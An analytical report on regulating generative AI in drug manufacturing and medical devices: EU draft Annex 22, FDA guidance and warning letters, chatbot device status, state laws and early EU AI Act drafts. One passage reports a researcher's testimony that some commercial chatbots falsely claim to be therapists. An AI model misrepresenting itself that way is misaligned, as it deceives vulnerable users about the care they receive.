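Feature attribution identifies which parts of an input led to a result. In a photograph of a tablet, software can colour the areas that most influenced the classifier. If the colour falls on a chipped edge, the classifier is probably using the right evidence. If it falls on the background, the developers may have photographed good tablets on one tray and defective ones on another, and the classifier may have learned to tell the trays apart. It could still get an excellent test score, because the test photographs show the same trays. The drafters want a person to review these features before anyone approves the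 test results.

An LLM can explain its rating of a deviation in fluent prose, but the explanation is also output from the model and may not describe the computation that produced the rating. Drapeau thinks a plausible explanation can be worse than none if it gives an inspector false confidence.

Some attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, which the drafters name, work without access to the inside of a model by changing the input and recording how the output changes. The factory could delete one sentence at a time from a report and see which deletion lowers the rating from high to medium. For a report of 40 sentences, with each deletion repeated ten times to average out random variation, this takes 400 runs, which is practical for a sample of reports. The method helps much less when an LLM writes a three-page investigation, because there is no single result to trace.

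#### Confidence thresholds

The classifier gives each tablet a defect score between 0 and 1. The factory might accept tablets that score below 0.1, reject those above 0.9 and send the rest to a person as "undecided". This works if the scores are calibrated, so that about 95% of tablets with a score of 0.95 are defective. The factory can check this by examining enough tablets.

An LLM also computes probabilities, but of the next piece of text. If it writes that a batch spent six hours at 25°C, a high probability means that those words fit well in the sentence, even if the report gave the temperature as 35°C. The vendor may also not disclose the probabilities.

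As a rough substitute, the factory could have the LLM rate each report ten times. If it answers "high" seven times and "medium" three times, a person should look at the report. This check depends on the random variation that the scope clause rules out, since a deterministic LLM would give ten identical answers. It also misses reports that the LLM rates wrongly every time. The factory would have to compare unanimous ratings with the judgement of experienced staff to find out how common these errors are. Agreement is harder even to define for longer texts, where any sentence may contain a different mistake.

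#### Change control

The tested classifier is a file on the factory's own computers. Staff can check every day that it hasn't changed by comparing its checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. If the factory fits brighter lamps or changes the tablets' coating, someone must decide whether to repeat the test and justify any decision not to. The draft also calls for regular monitoring, because a slowly dimming lamp can spoil the results even if nobody has changed the system.

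With a hosted LLM, the vendor holds the model file. Drapeau notes that the vendor can change the LLM, the hidden instructions sent with each request, the safety filters or the supporting computers, and the manufacturer may not see the change. A contract for a fixed version and weekly reruns of standard cases would help, as with a bank's loan-memo tool, but neither gives the certainty of a checksum.

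A factory could get that certainty from an open-weight LLM, one whose developer publishes its numerical settings. The factory would install the LLM on its own servers and control the file as it does the classifier's. This arrangement solves what is probably the most serious of the four problems, but the draft rules it out too.

### Variable assays and variable people

Drapeau objects to the emphasis on determinism because drug makers have never depended on identical results. To measure the potency of some biological drugs, for example, laboratories expose living cells to them, and cells do not respond exactly the same way twice. Laboratories therefore measure the variation, set limits in advance and check that each run of the test is working properly. People vary even more, and GMP controls that variation through training, written procedures and supervision.

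The comparison with laboratory tests works for random variation. If a single potency measurement has a typical error of 10%, the average of four independent measurements has a typical error of 5%, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. An LLM's mistakes may not cancel, because it may misunderstand the same abbreviation in all four runs. A laboratory can detect a constant error by testing a sample of known potency. The nearest equivalent for an LLM is to test it on a set of reports with known ratings, but this reveals only the mistakes it makes on those reports.

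Human reviewers are a closer comparison for an LLM, since they also misread documents. But 50 reviewers have different weaknesses, and one often notices what another has missed. If a company uses one LLM at every site, the same weaknesses affect all its reports.

In a November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online article, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure of this kind. A European drug company used an AI tool to rate deviations, and its quality team approved each rating. Every rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, but a later review found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low when some should have been high. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it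 gave a low or medium rating.

Bhandari does not say whether the tool was generative. A deterministic model could have failed in the same way, so his case supports Drapeau's view that determinism is a poor test of whether a model is fit for use. The quality team could not see the pattern, much like a loan officer who reads one memo at a time.

#### Testing the person and the AI together

Drapeau would have manufacturers test a person and an AI system together, much as they already test staff and equipment together for sterile filling. In an aseptic process simulation, staff carry out the whole filling procedure with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. If microbes grow in it, the process has failed, whether the cause was the room, the equipment or somebody's technique. A company would similarly qualify one reviewer to use one version of an LLM for one task, and reassess that reviewer if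 the version or the task changed. The test could include planted mistakes, such as an invented reference or an altered figure, and the reviewer would work under normal time pressure.

The draft annex already allows something similar for models within its scope. If a model only advises a person, the manufacturer may test the model less but must monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and the person may have to review every output. Bhandari considers the human oversight harder than the testing, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

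IFPMA accepts that people tend to trust automated results without checking them thoroughly, and says that humanlike output may make this more common. Suppose an LLM rates 20 of every 1,000 deviations wrongly. A reviewer who catches 90% of these mistakes misses two. If months of good ratings make the reviewer less careful and they catch only 50%, they miss ten. A single qualifying test would not reveal this decline, so the company would have to keep planting mistakes to test the reviewer. It would also need someone to compare results across sites, as Bhandari's client eventually did.

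#### Measuring the old process

The drafters want a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must know how well its people perform. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this. Suppose a factory mixes 400 defective tablets in with good ones, and its inspectors find 360 of the defective ones while a classifier finds 380. The classifier does better overall, but if only 20 of the defective tablets had hairline cracks and it found 18 of those, its true success rate on cracks could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The drafters therefore want enough test data for every subgroup.

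This is as demanding for a tablet classifier as for an LLM, and the drafters did not treat it as a reason to exclude classifiers.

### Random output and vendor changes

An LLM's answer to the same question can change from one day to the next, either by chance or because the vendor has changed the model. A manufacturer can do much more about chance than about the vendor's changes.

Chance affects an LLM's output because software picks each next piece of text at random, favouring those to which the LLM assigns a higher probability. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces appear. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely piece, and most of the variation disappears. A little may remain because a busy server can do its arithmetic in a different order, and tiny rounding differences occasionally change which piece is most likely.

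Repeatable output makes an LLM easier to test but does not make it accurate. If an LLM set to zero temperature misplaces a decimal point when reading a report, it will usually make the same mistake when it reads that report again.

No temperature setting can stop a vendor from replacing the LLM; only change control addresses that risk. Suppose the factory sets the temperature to zero, tests the LLM on 500 reports in May and finds that each report gets the same rating every time. In June the vendor installs an update, and the LLM starts rating leaks as less serious. It may be just as repeatable as before, but the May test results no longer apply to it.

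The scope clause therefore excludes LLMs because of the less serious of the two problems. The drafters could instead drop the demand for identical outputs and require manufacturers to control the version they use. This would allow LLMs that run on the factory's own servers but exclude hosted ones whose vendors will not keep a version unchanged. Manufacturers would still have to deal with attribution and confidence, which are difficult wherever the LLM runs.

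### Consultation and revision

The European Commission and PIC/S took comments from 7 July to 7 October 2025 (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025). They received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to EMA's (2026) notes of a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, trade associations asked for a more flexible approach that might allow generative AI even in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supported it. The regulators replied that they had no position yet.

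*European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents to the consultation had also objected to banning a technology by name. They wanted the rules to depend on what manufacturers use the technology for and how they control it.

#### Industry's case

IFPMA set out the argument more fully in March 2026. It called the draft prescriptive and restrictive, and noted that other countries might adopt it through PIC/S. It wants regulators to start from existing rules on computer systems and quality risk, and to add requirements only for hazards those rules don't cover. It describes a shift towards judging a model by how much it influences a decision and by the consequences if that decision is wrong. Under that approach, a model that suggests which deviations to read first would need less evidence than one that releases batches for sale.

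This is a sensible way to rank uses, and it would let a manufacturer present test results that the draft makes irrelevant. But IFPMA's examples of generative AI are drafting reports, analysing trends and searching documents, with a trained person checking the output. The draft already allows much of that as non-critical work. IFPMA describes no generative model that has performed well in a critical application, so its case rests mainly on the argument that it is unfair to exclude a technology that might succeed.

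Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, explained the choice in an interview in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). He said the drafters would consider whether they could stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead assess a model's impact on quality and patients and how a manufacturer can reduce the risks.

#### The workshop of summer 2026

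To help the drafters decide, the EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts spoke in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. Many of the questions concerned guardrails, which are checks or limits placed around a model. A guardrail might block a summary that includes a number not found in the original report.

According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked how reliably guardrails can catch invented data, how they stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what risks arise when an outside company runs them. It also asked whether any critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards, and whether safeguards can require so much effort that manufacturers should not use the technology at all.

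Unlike the determinism test, these questions cover vendor changes and the quality of evidence. EMA invited academics and other regulators, but people from industry and professional associations led the discussion of all six topics on its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). These people know how factories work, but they are less likely to volunteer that a use is too dangerous to allow.

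#### Timetable and present status

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the European Commission a final text. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The dates are compatible because publication comes after the Commission receives the text.

The inspectors plan to finish Annex 22 together with the revised Annex 11, which could delay Annex 22. Paris reported in the spring that the drafters had reviewed the comments on Annex 22 but still had to examine about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 in detail.

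Bhandari still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, and PIC/S had announced no final version by 12 November. The draft's ban on LLMs in critical work therefore has no formal force yet. A manufacturer that used an LLM for such work now would have to validate it under the 2011 version of Annex 11 and convince an inspector who has probably read the draft.

### The FDA's credibility assessment

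In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about drugs. The guidance covers manufacturing as well as clinical research. It excludes certain uses of AI, such as drug discovery and office work with no effect on patient safety or drug quality, but does not exclude generative AI as a technology.

A company following the guidance would assess whether a model's output is credible for one defined purpose, in seven steps:

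1. State the question that the model will help to answer, such as whether a tablet is free of defects.
2. Define the model's role and the other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the risk, from the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for that level of risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
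7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its purpose.

If the model is inadequate, the company can gather more evidence, reduce the model's influence, add controls, improve the model or stop using it for that purpose.

The same steps would suit both the tablet classifier and the LLM that rates deviations. The company would need strong evidence if the LLM alone decided which deviations staff investigate, because its influence would then be high, and less evidence if quality staff read every report anyway. An LLM could still fail at the last step, because changes to a hosted model are as hard to see in the United States as in Europe, but the failure would be due to insufficient evidence for a particular use.

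The FDA's method gives companies less certainty. The EU draft specifies, for example, who may see the test data, whereas a company following the FDA's steps has to judge how much evidence is enough and may learn only later that the agency disagrees. The FDA guidance was also still a draft when Drapeau wrote about it in August 2026, 19 months after publication, and such guidance does not normally bind companies even when final.

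The two agencies diverged despite being in contact. In January 2026 they issued ten joint principles on AI in drug development, although IFPMA notes that these do not specifically address manufacturing. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, says two FDA employees serve on the Annex 22 drafting group, though Drapeau describes the FDA as an observer. American factories that export to the EU would have to meet the European rules in any case.

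### A warning letter about AI-written specifications

In April 2026 the FDA applied a much older rule to a manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications, which set the limits a drug must meet, and master production records, which contain the instructions for making each batch. According to Drapeau, these documents went into use without adequate review by the company's quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting them. The FDA's warning letter has a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI.

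The regulation the FDA cited has made the quality unit responsible for approving specifications since 1978. The duty is the same whether a chemist, a consultant or an LLM wrote the draft. The FDA therefore did not need to decide whether the AI was deterministic or had been validated, or to wait for final guidance on AI.

The old rule has shortcomings. The FDA acted only after the documents were in use, and the quality unit's duty to review a specification doesn't include a method for finding the mistakes an LLM is likely to make. A wrong impurity limit can look as professional as the right one, so reviewers would have to check the figures against laboratory data.

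Under the draft Annex 22, the company would first have had to ask whether writing a specification is a critical application. If it is, the company should not have used an LLM at all, even with careful review. The FDA, by contrast, objected to the inadequate review. A company whose quality unit had checked the documents properly before approving them could have used the same AI without breaking the FDA's rule.

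## General-purpose chatbots and US medical device law

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. Unlike the bank agencies, which excluded generative AI from their guidance, the FDA has not excluded it from its device rules. But the FDA does not review ChatGPT before people ask it about a rash or chest pain. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

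### Intended use

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The definition has depended on intention since 1938. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, describes intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements about the product can show that intent, and so can its design or the way they distribute it.

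Suppose a developer offers an LLM as a chatbot for writing, programming and conversation. Another company licenses it and sells an app that tells people whether a mole is cancerous. The app is a medical device, but the chatbot may not be, even if both give the same answer about a mole. The FDA wrote that developers do not generally intend foundation models for use as devices, but that a product built on one can be a device.

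The rule is sensible for most products. Without it, the FDA might have to review magnifying glasses and encyclopaedias because people use them to examine moles and look up symptoms. A general chatbot, unlike an encyclopaedia, can ask how long a mole has been growing and then give an opinion on it. It will often give anyone who asks a diagnosis or treatment recommendation specific to them, and the FDA's existing policy is to regulate software that does this for patients.

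A disclaimer helps a developer argue that a chatbot is not a medical device, but it does not settle the question, because the FDA can also consider the product's design. LLMs are harder to classify because they can do more than their developers planned. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's conversation with a doctor. If the tool hallucinates a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, producing that diagnosis is much closer to what a medical device does than to note-taking.

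The maker of a product that is not a device avoids the whole framework, including registration, any review before sale, manufacturing quality rules and the duty to report injuries. Without required injury reports, the FDA has no regular way to learn how often a chatbot's bad advice hurts someone.

### The Cures Act exclusion

In December 2016 Congress excluded five categories of software from the definition of a device, in the 21st Century Cures Act. One category is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out the four conditions that such software must meet:

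1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
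4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any one of these conditions can still be a device. According to Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, the exclusion was based on the idea that a physician who can check the basis for a recommendation is still the one practising medicine. The FDA had relied on a similar idea in a draft software policy of the 1980s. Congress also let the FDA bring excluded software back under regulation if serious safety concerns emerged.

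The third condition requires that the software's recommendations be for a health professional, so the exclusion does not cover a chatbot that advises patients. An FDA official said in March 2026 that software giving recommendations to a patient would fail this condition (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, event transcript, 2026). If a general chatbot that patients use is outside device law, the reason is its intended use.

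### How the FDA read the conditions in 2022 and 2026

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly. It was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It therefore suggested that excluded software should offer a prioritised list of options instead of one specific answer, according to Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023). Under this interpretation, software that recommended a single antibiotic could be a device even if the doctor could check every step of its reasoning. The agency also dropped an earlier proposal to be lenient with low-risk tools that failed some of the conditions (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

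Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point about the statute, which refers to "recommendations" without requiring several. But the FDA reasonably worried that a doctor shown one possible diagnosis, instead of several to choose between, might just accept it.

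The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency still holds that software giving one specific answer fails the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the law if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The software remains a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without new legislation from Congress.

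Faruq and Deoras gave pairs of examples to show where this leniency stops. The FDA would not take action against a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same tool if the prediction were for the next 24 hours, because a doctor might not have time to examine the reasons for it. The leniency also covers a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnosis, but not one that analyses the image itself.

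#### Whether an LLM can qualify

An official said in the FDA transcript that an LLM for doctors can qualify for the exclusion if it "can sufficiently enable" them to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the software and what data they relied on.

This is easier for some designs than for others. If an LLM recommends an antibiotic and links to the supporting passage in a clinical guideline, a doctor can read the passage and disagree. If the LLM answers from its training alone, the doctor has only its explanation, which may be unreliable. The FDA also says that software fails the second condition if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. An LLM trained on much of the internet could easily have this problem.

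The January guidance is therefore not a general exemption for generative AI. But Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said that it and the wellness guidance issued the same day would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They add that the FDA issued both without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size.

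### The wellness policy

The Cures Act also excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) goes further and says the agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. These products must have only a wellness purpose, such as fitness, relaxation, sleep or weight management.

A maker may mention a disease in limited ways. It can say that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but claiming that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder takes it outside the policy. Both claims could describe the same conversations between a chatbot and lonely or anxious people.

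The FDA's test for low risk is mainly about physical hazards. The agency asks whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of products that fail the test, such as sunlamps, lasers and implants, could all injure the body directly. A chatbot's main hazard is that someone will believe a wrong answer, and the FDA does not explain how to assess that.

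The FDA had recognised the difficulty in 2024, when it described an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug. It would normally leave such an app unregulated. But a generative version might invent an interaction or direct the patient to a different treatment, which this lenient policy was never meant to cover.

Some companies already add generative AI features without FDA review. Dexcom added one to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that the feature did not require a submission to the agency.

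### The same question put to three products

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had a tight chest and an aching left arm since breakfast. Someone gives this description to three products and asks each, "Is it his heart?" Each replies that he may be having a heart attack and needs an ambulance.

A man asks a general-purpose chatbot a health question. Its maker offers it for all kinds of tasks and warns users not to rely on it for diagnosis. The chatbot gives him a possible diagnosis and tells him what to do, but under the maker's view of its intended use, it is not a medical device.

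The wellness app is sold for managing stress and improving sleep. FDA policy allows it to tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but not to name a disease or prompt a specific medical action. A reply that mentions a heart attack and an ambulance breaks both restrictions. The FDA would probably not punish the app's maker for that reply, but a cautious maker who follows the policy closely has a reason to write a vaguer one, which would be worse for this man.

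At the hospital, a nurse enters the same details into a tool made for emergency staff. This tool is almost certainly a device. It fails the fourth condition because the decision is urgent and staff have little time to review the tool's reasoning. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses heart-test reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.

Of the three products, the hospital tool is the most clearly subject to review, even though its users are trained to notice mistakes. This is partly justified, because staff may trust a tool their hospital chose, and one fault could affect every patient there. But the man at home has no one to correct the chatbot if it wrongly tells him that he has strained a muscle.

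Whether the FDA would enforce the law against a professional tool depends partly on the patient's complaint. For chronic low back pain, it would not do so if the tool recommends one course of care and meets the other conditions. The complaint makes no difference to the chatbot's legal position, which depends on what its maker intends rather than on how dangerous the question is.

### Tests of chatbots' medical advice

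*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested whether two popular LLMs would act like regulated devices when a simulated clinician asked for help in a range of scenarios. The 2024 preprint reported that the LLMs readily gave device-like advice even when instructed to stay within the FDA's guidelines. They did so most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

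The study classified the LLMs' advice by kind, not by correctness. Telling a bystander to call an ambulance, for example, may be both device-like and correct. The models are now at least two years old, and the FDA has since become more lenient about single recommendations. But it still treats urgent advice as a device function, so the emergency results remain relevant. They suggest that a developer cannot keep an LLM within a legal category through instructions alone.

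In a larger experiment on whether chatbots help the public, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide where to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs or to a control group that could use any other method, such as a web search. On their own, the LLMs identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in about 56%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%, no better than the control group.

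Much of the LLMs' knowledge therefore did not help the participants. People may leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Although the participants were not ill and newer models may ask better questions, the experiment is a strong reason not to judge a consumer chatbot by its exam results alone. It gives limited support to the fear that chatbots are worse than nothing, since the control group chose the right level of care about as often as those using LLMs.

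Neither study measured injuries to real patients. Surveys and reviews mainly show that people use the tools. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that general LLMs come with statements against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions.

### The critics' case for regulating chatbots

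OpenAI made the question of intended use more pressing in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Writing for a health-law centre at Harvard, Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that the product's intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care. They call it an unregulated medical device and say the FDA "should be obligated" to intervene.

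Their argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot, because a developer that builds a separate health service and invites people to upload their records should expect questions about symptoms. The FDA's definition of intended use lets it count that design as evidence. OpenAI could answer that explaining a test result or preparing someone for an appointment is education, not diagnosis. The FDA would probably have to look at what the service does in typical conversations.

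An obligation on the FDA to intervene would be hard to enforce. In 1985 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the FDA, that courts should generally let an agency decide whether to take enforcement action.

Others want the FDA's authority to depend less on marketing. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would probably require Congress to change the definition of a device, and lawmakers would need some way to exclude search engines and textbooks.

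### The FDA's discussions since 2024

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI. The agency told the committee that classifying a device by risk might be difficult if the limits of its intended use were unclear. It added that a device maker may know little about the foundation model inside its product.

In November 2025 the committee discussed digital mental health devices. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of LLM users said they had used one for mental health.

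On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions, and took comments until 19 October. Many companies had expected draft guidance instead, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA said the paper proposed no change in policy. When the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance followed years later.

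#### How the FDA might test generative devices

The FDA doubts that its usual tests will work for generative AI. Reviewers normally want results from a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's paper as saying that the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The agency suggests assessing competence instead, somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. A device would undergo standard tests of knowledge and safety, and its maker would then confirm the results with real patient data, actors playing patients, or supervised use.

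Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that these steps are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, which suggests that the old framework fits better than the new terms imply. But she sees a gap in a basic earlier step, because the FDA does not discuss how a maker should specify what a generative device must do. Without a specification, it is hard to say what counts as passing.

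The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has said similar things about other devices but has been reluctant to act on them. A pilot programme called TEMPO already does this in part, by letting companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

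#### The question the paper leaves open

The FDA would rank risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. The three products in the heart-attack example look much alike on this scale, since each tells someone to take an action on which a life may depend. But the scale applies only to devices, and Covington points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices. The paper says only that "some or all" of the functions now used in health care may fall outside its focus.

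Companies have adapted to this uncertainty. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by handling paperwork. She said nobody wants to be first through an untested process. This may delay the products that would have had the most testing, while general chatbots continue to answer the same questions.

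### How deliberate the exclusion is

In 2016, Congress deliberately excluded some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. It was concerned with who checks the software's advice and did not have generative AI in mind. The FDA loosened its interpretation of that exclusion in January 2026, partly to promote AI. These decisions mostly affect wellness products and tools for doctors.

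General-purpose chatbots fall outside US medical device law largely because the 1938 definition of a device depends on the product's intended use. No statute or guidance excludes them, and the FDA has never given a reason for leaving them out comparable to the bank agencies' description of the technology as "novel and rapidly evolving". The FDA could act against a chatbot under existing law if it could show that the maker intended it for diagnosis.

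The longer the FDA waits, the more its inaction looks like a choice. It has known about the problem since at least 2024, yet it left the main question out of a paper on exactly this technology. The public record does not show whether the agency doubts its legal powers, a subject the paper also leaves out, or does not want to slow down products that the administration favours.

### Who acts in the gap

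#### States and consumer protection

States have concentrated on mental health. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but allowed licensed therapists to use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care, and Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

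These laws cover some products that the FDA does not, but several of them also depend on what a company offers or claims. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside a therapy law for the same reason it falls outside device law, even when people confide in it. California avoids part of this problem by regulating how a chatbot responds to a dangerous situation.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about any product, whether or not it is a medical device. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

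Texas had already applied consumer law to a hospital tool in 2024, when its attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies. The company sold generative AI that summarised patients' records and had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. Consumer law works well against false figures but is hard to use against a company that makes no claims about its product's performance.

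#### Hospitals and their accreditors

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up governance, test tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems. This resembles what banks do under model-risk guidance, and it applies to tools the FDA does not review. But the guidance is voluntary, not every hospital has the staff to follow it, and it does not help patients who use chatbots at home. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise their AI tools closely but that vendors do not always keep products working well.

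#### Developers

Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour faster than any regulator can. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria from 262 doctors, and other companies can use it too. HealthBench measures how good a model's replies are, so it would not detect the problem Bean and colleagues found, that people fail to benefit from good replies.

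OpenAI's usage policy forbids people to use its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The rule mainly restricts people who would use ChatGPT to advise others, and it doesn't stop the chatbot from answering a user's own medical questions. It may also help OpenAI argue that it doesn't intend ChatGPT as a medical device.

#### Courts

Injured users and their families can sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI's developer go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on either point.

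Courts act only after someone has been hurt, and a patient who received bad advice must prove that it caused the harm. But courts have more freedom to hear claims about chatbots than about some regulated products. Federal law blocks many state lawsuits over high-risk devices that the FDA has approved, because a jury's verdict could conflict with the agency's requirements. The maker of a chatbot that never went through that approval process cannot use this defence.

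## How the EU AI Act first left out general-purpose AI and then gave it separate rules

The EU's AI Act is a general law on AI, covering uses from toys to border control. In November 2021, while governments were still negotiating it, one draft left out general-purpose AI. The Act that came into force in August 2024 instead has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break its rules. The drafts show why governments wanted the exclusion and why they gave it up.

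The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, each amend the proposal and then have to agree on one text. A different country chairs the Council every six months, and this "presidency" writes the Council's compromise drafts.

### Duties that follow a product's purpose

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law. Under that law, for example, a toy maker decides what age group a toy is for, checks it against the safety requirements for such toys, documents the result and adds the CE mark before selling it.

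Under the proposal, an AI system's "provider", usually the company that developed it and sold it under its own name, would likewise state the system's intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If that purpose was on a list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, the provider would have to meet requirements on training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of most other systems would have few or no duties.

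Basing duties on a system's stated purpose works for a company that trains a small model to rank applicants for office jobs. The company knows which past applications it used and can test whether the model marks women down. An LLM developer can't state a single purpose, because the same model can rank applicants, translate letters and fix software. The developer has no duties if the model counts as having no purpose, but if it counts as having every possible purpose, the developer must test it for hiring, lending and exam marking without knowing the applicants, the borrowers or the exams.

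The product-safety approach also creates a problem for a company that builds on an LLM. If a small firm buys access to the model and sells a tool that ranks CVs, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it would be responsible for training data it has never seen.

OpenAI had been selling access to its GPT-3 model since 2020, but the Commission did not mention general-purpose AI in its proposal.

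### The Slovenian exclusion of November 2021

Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added Article 52a, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling or using one would therefore not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the drafters' wide-ranging examples of such systems, which include speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation.

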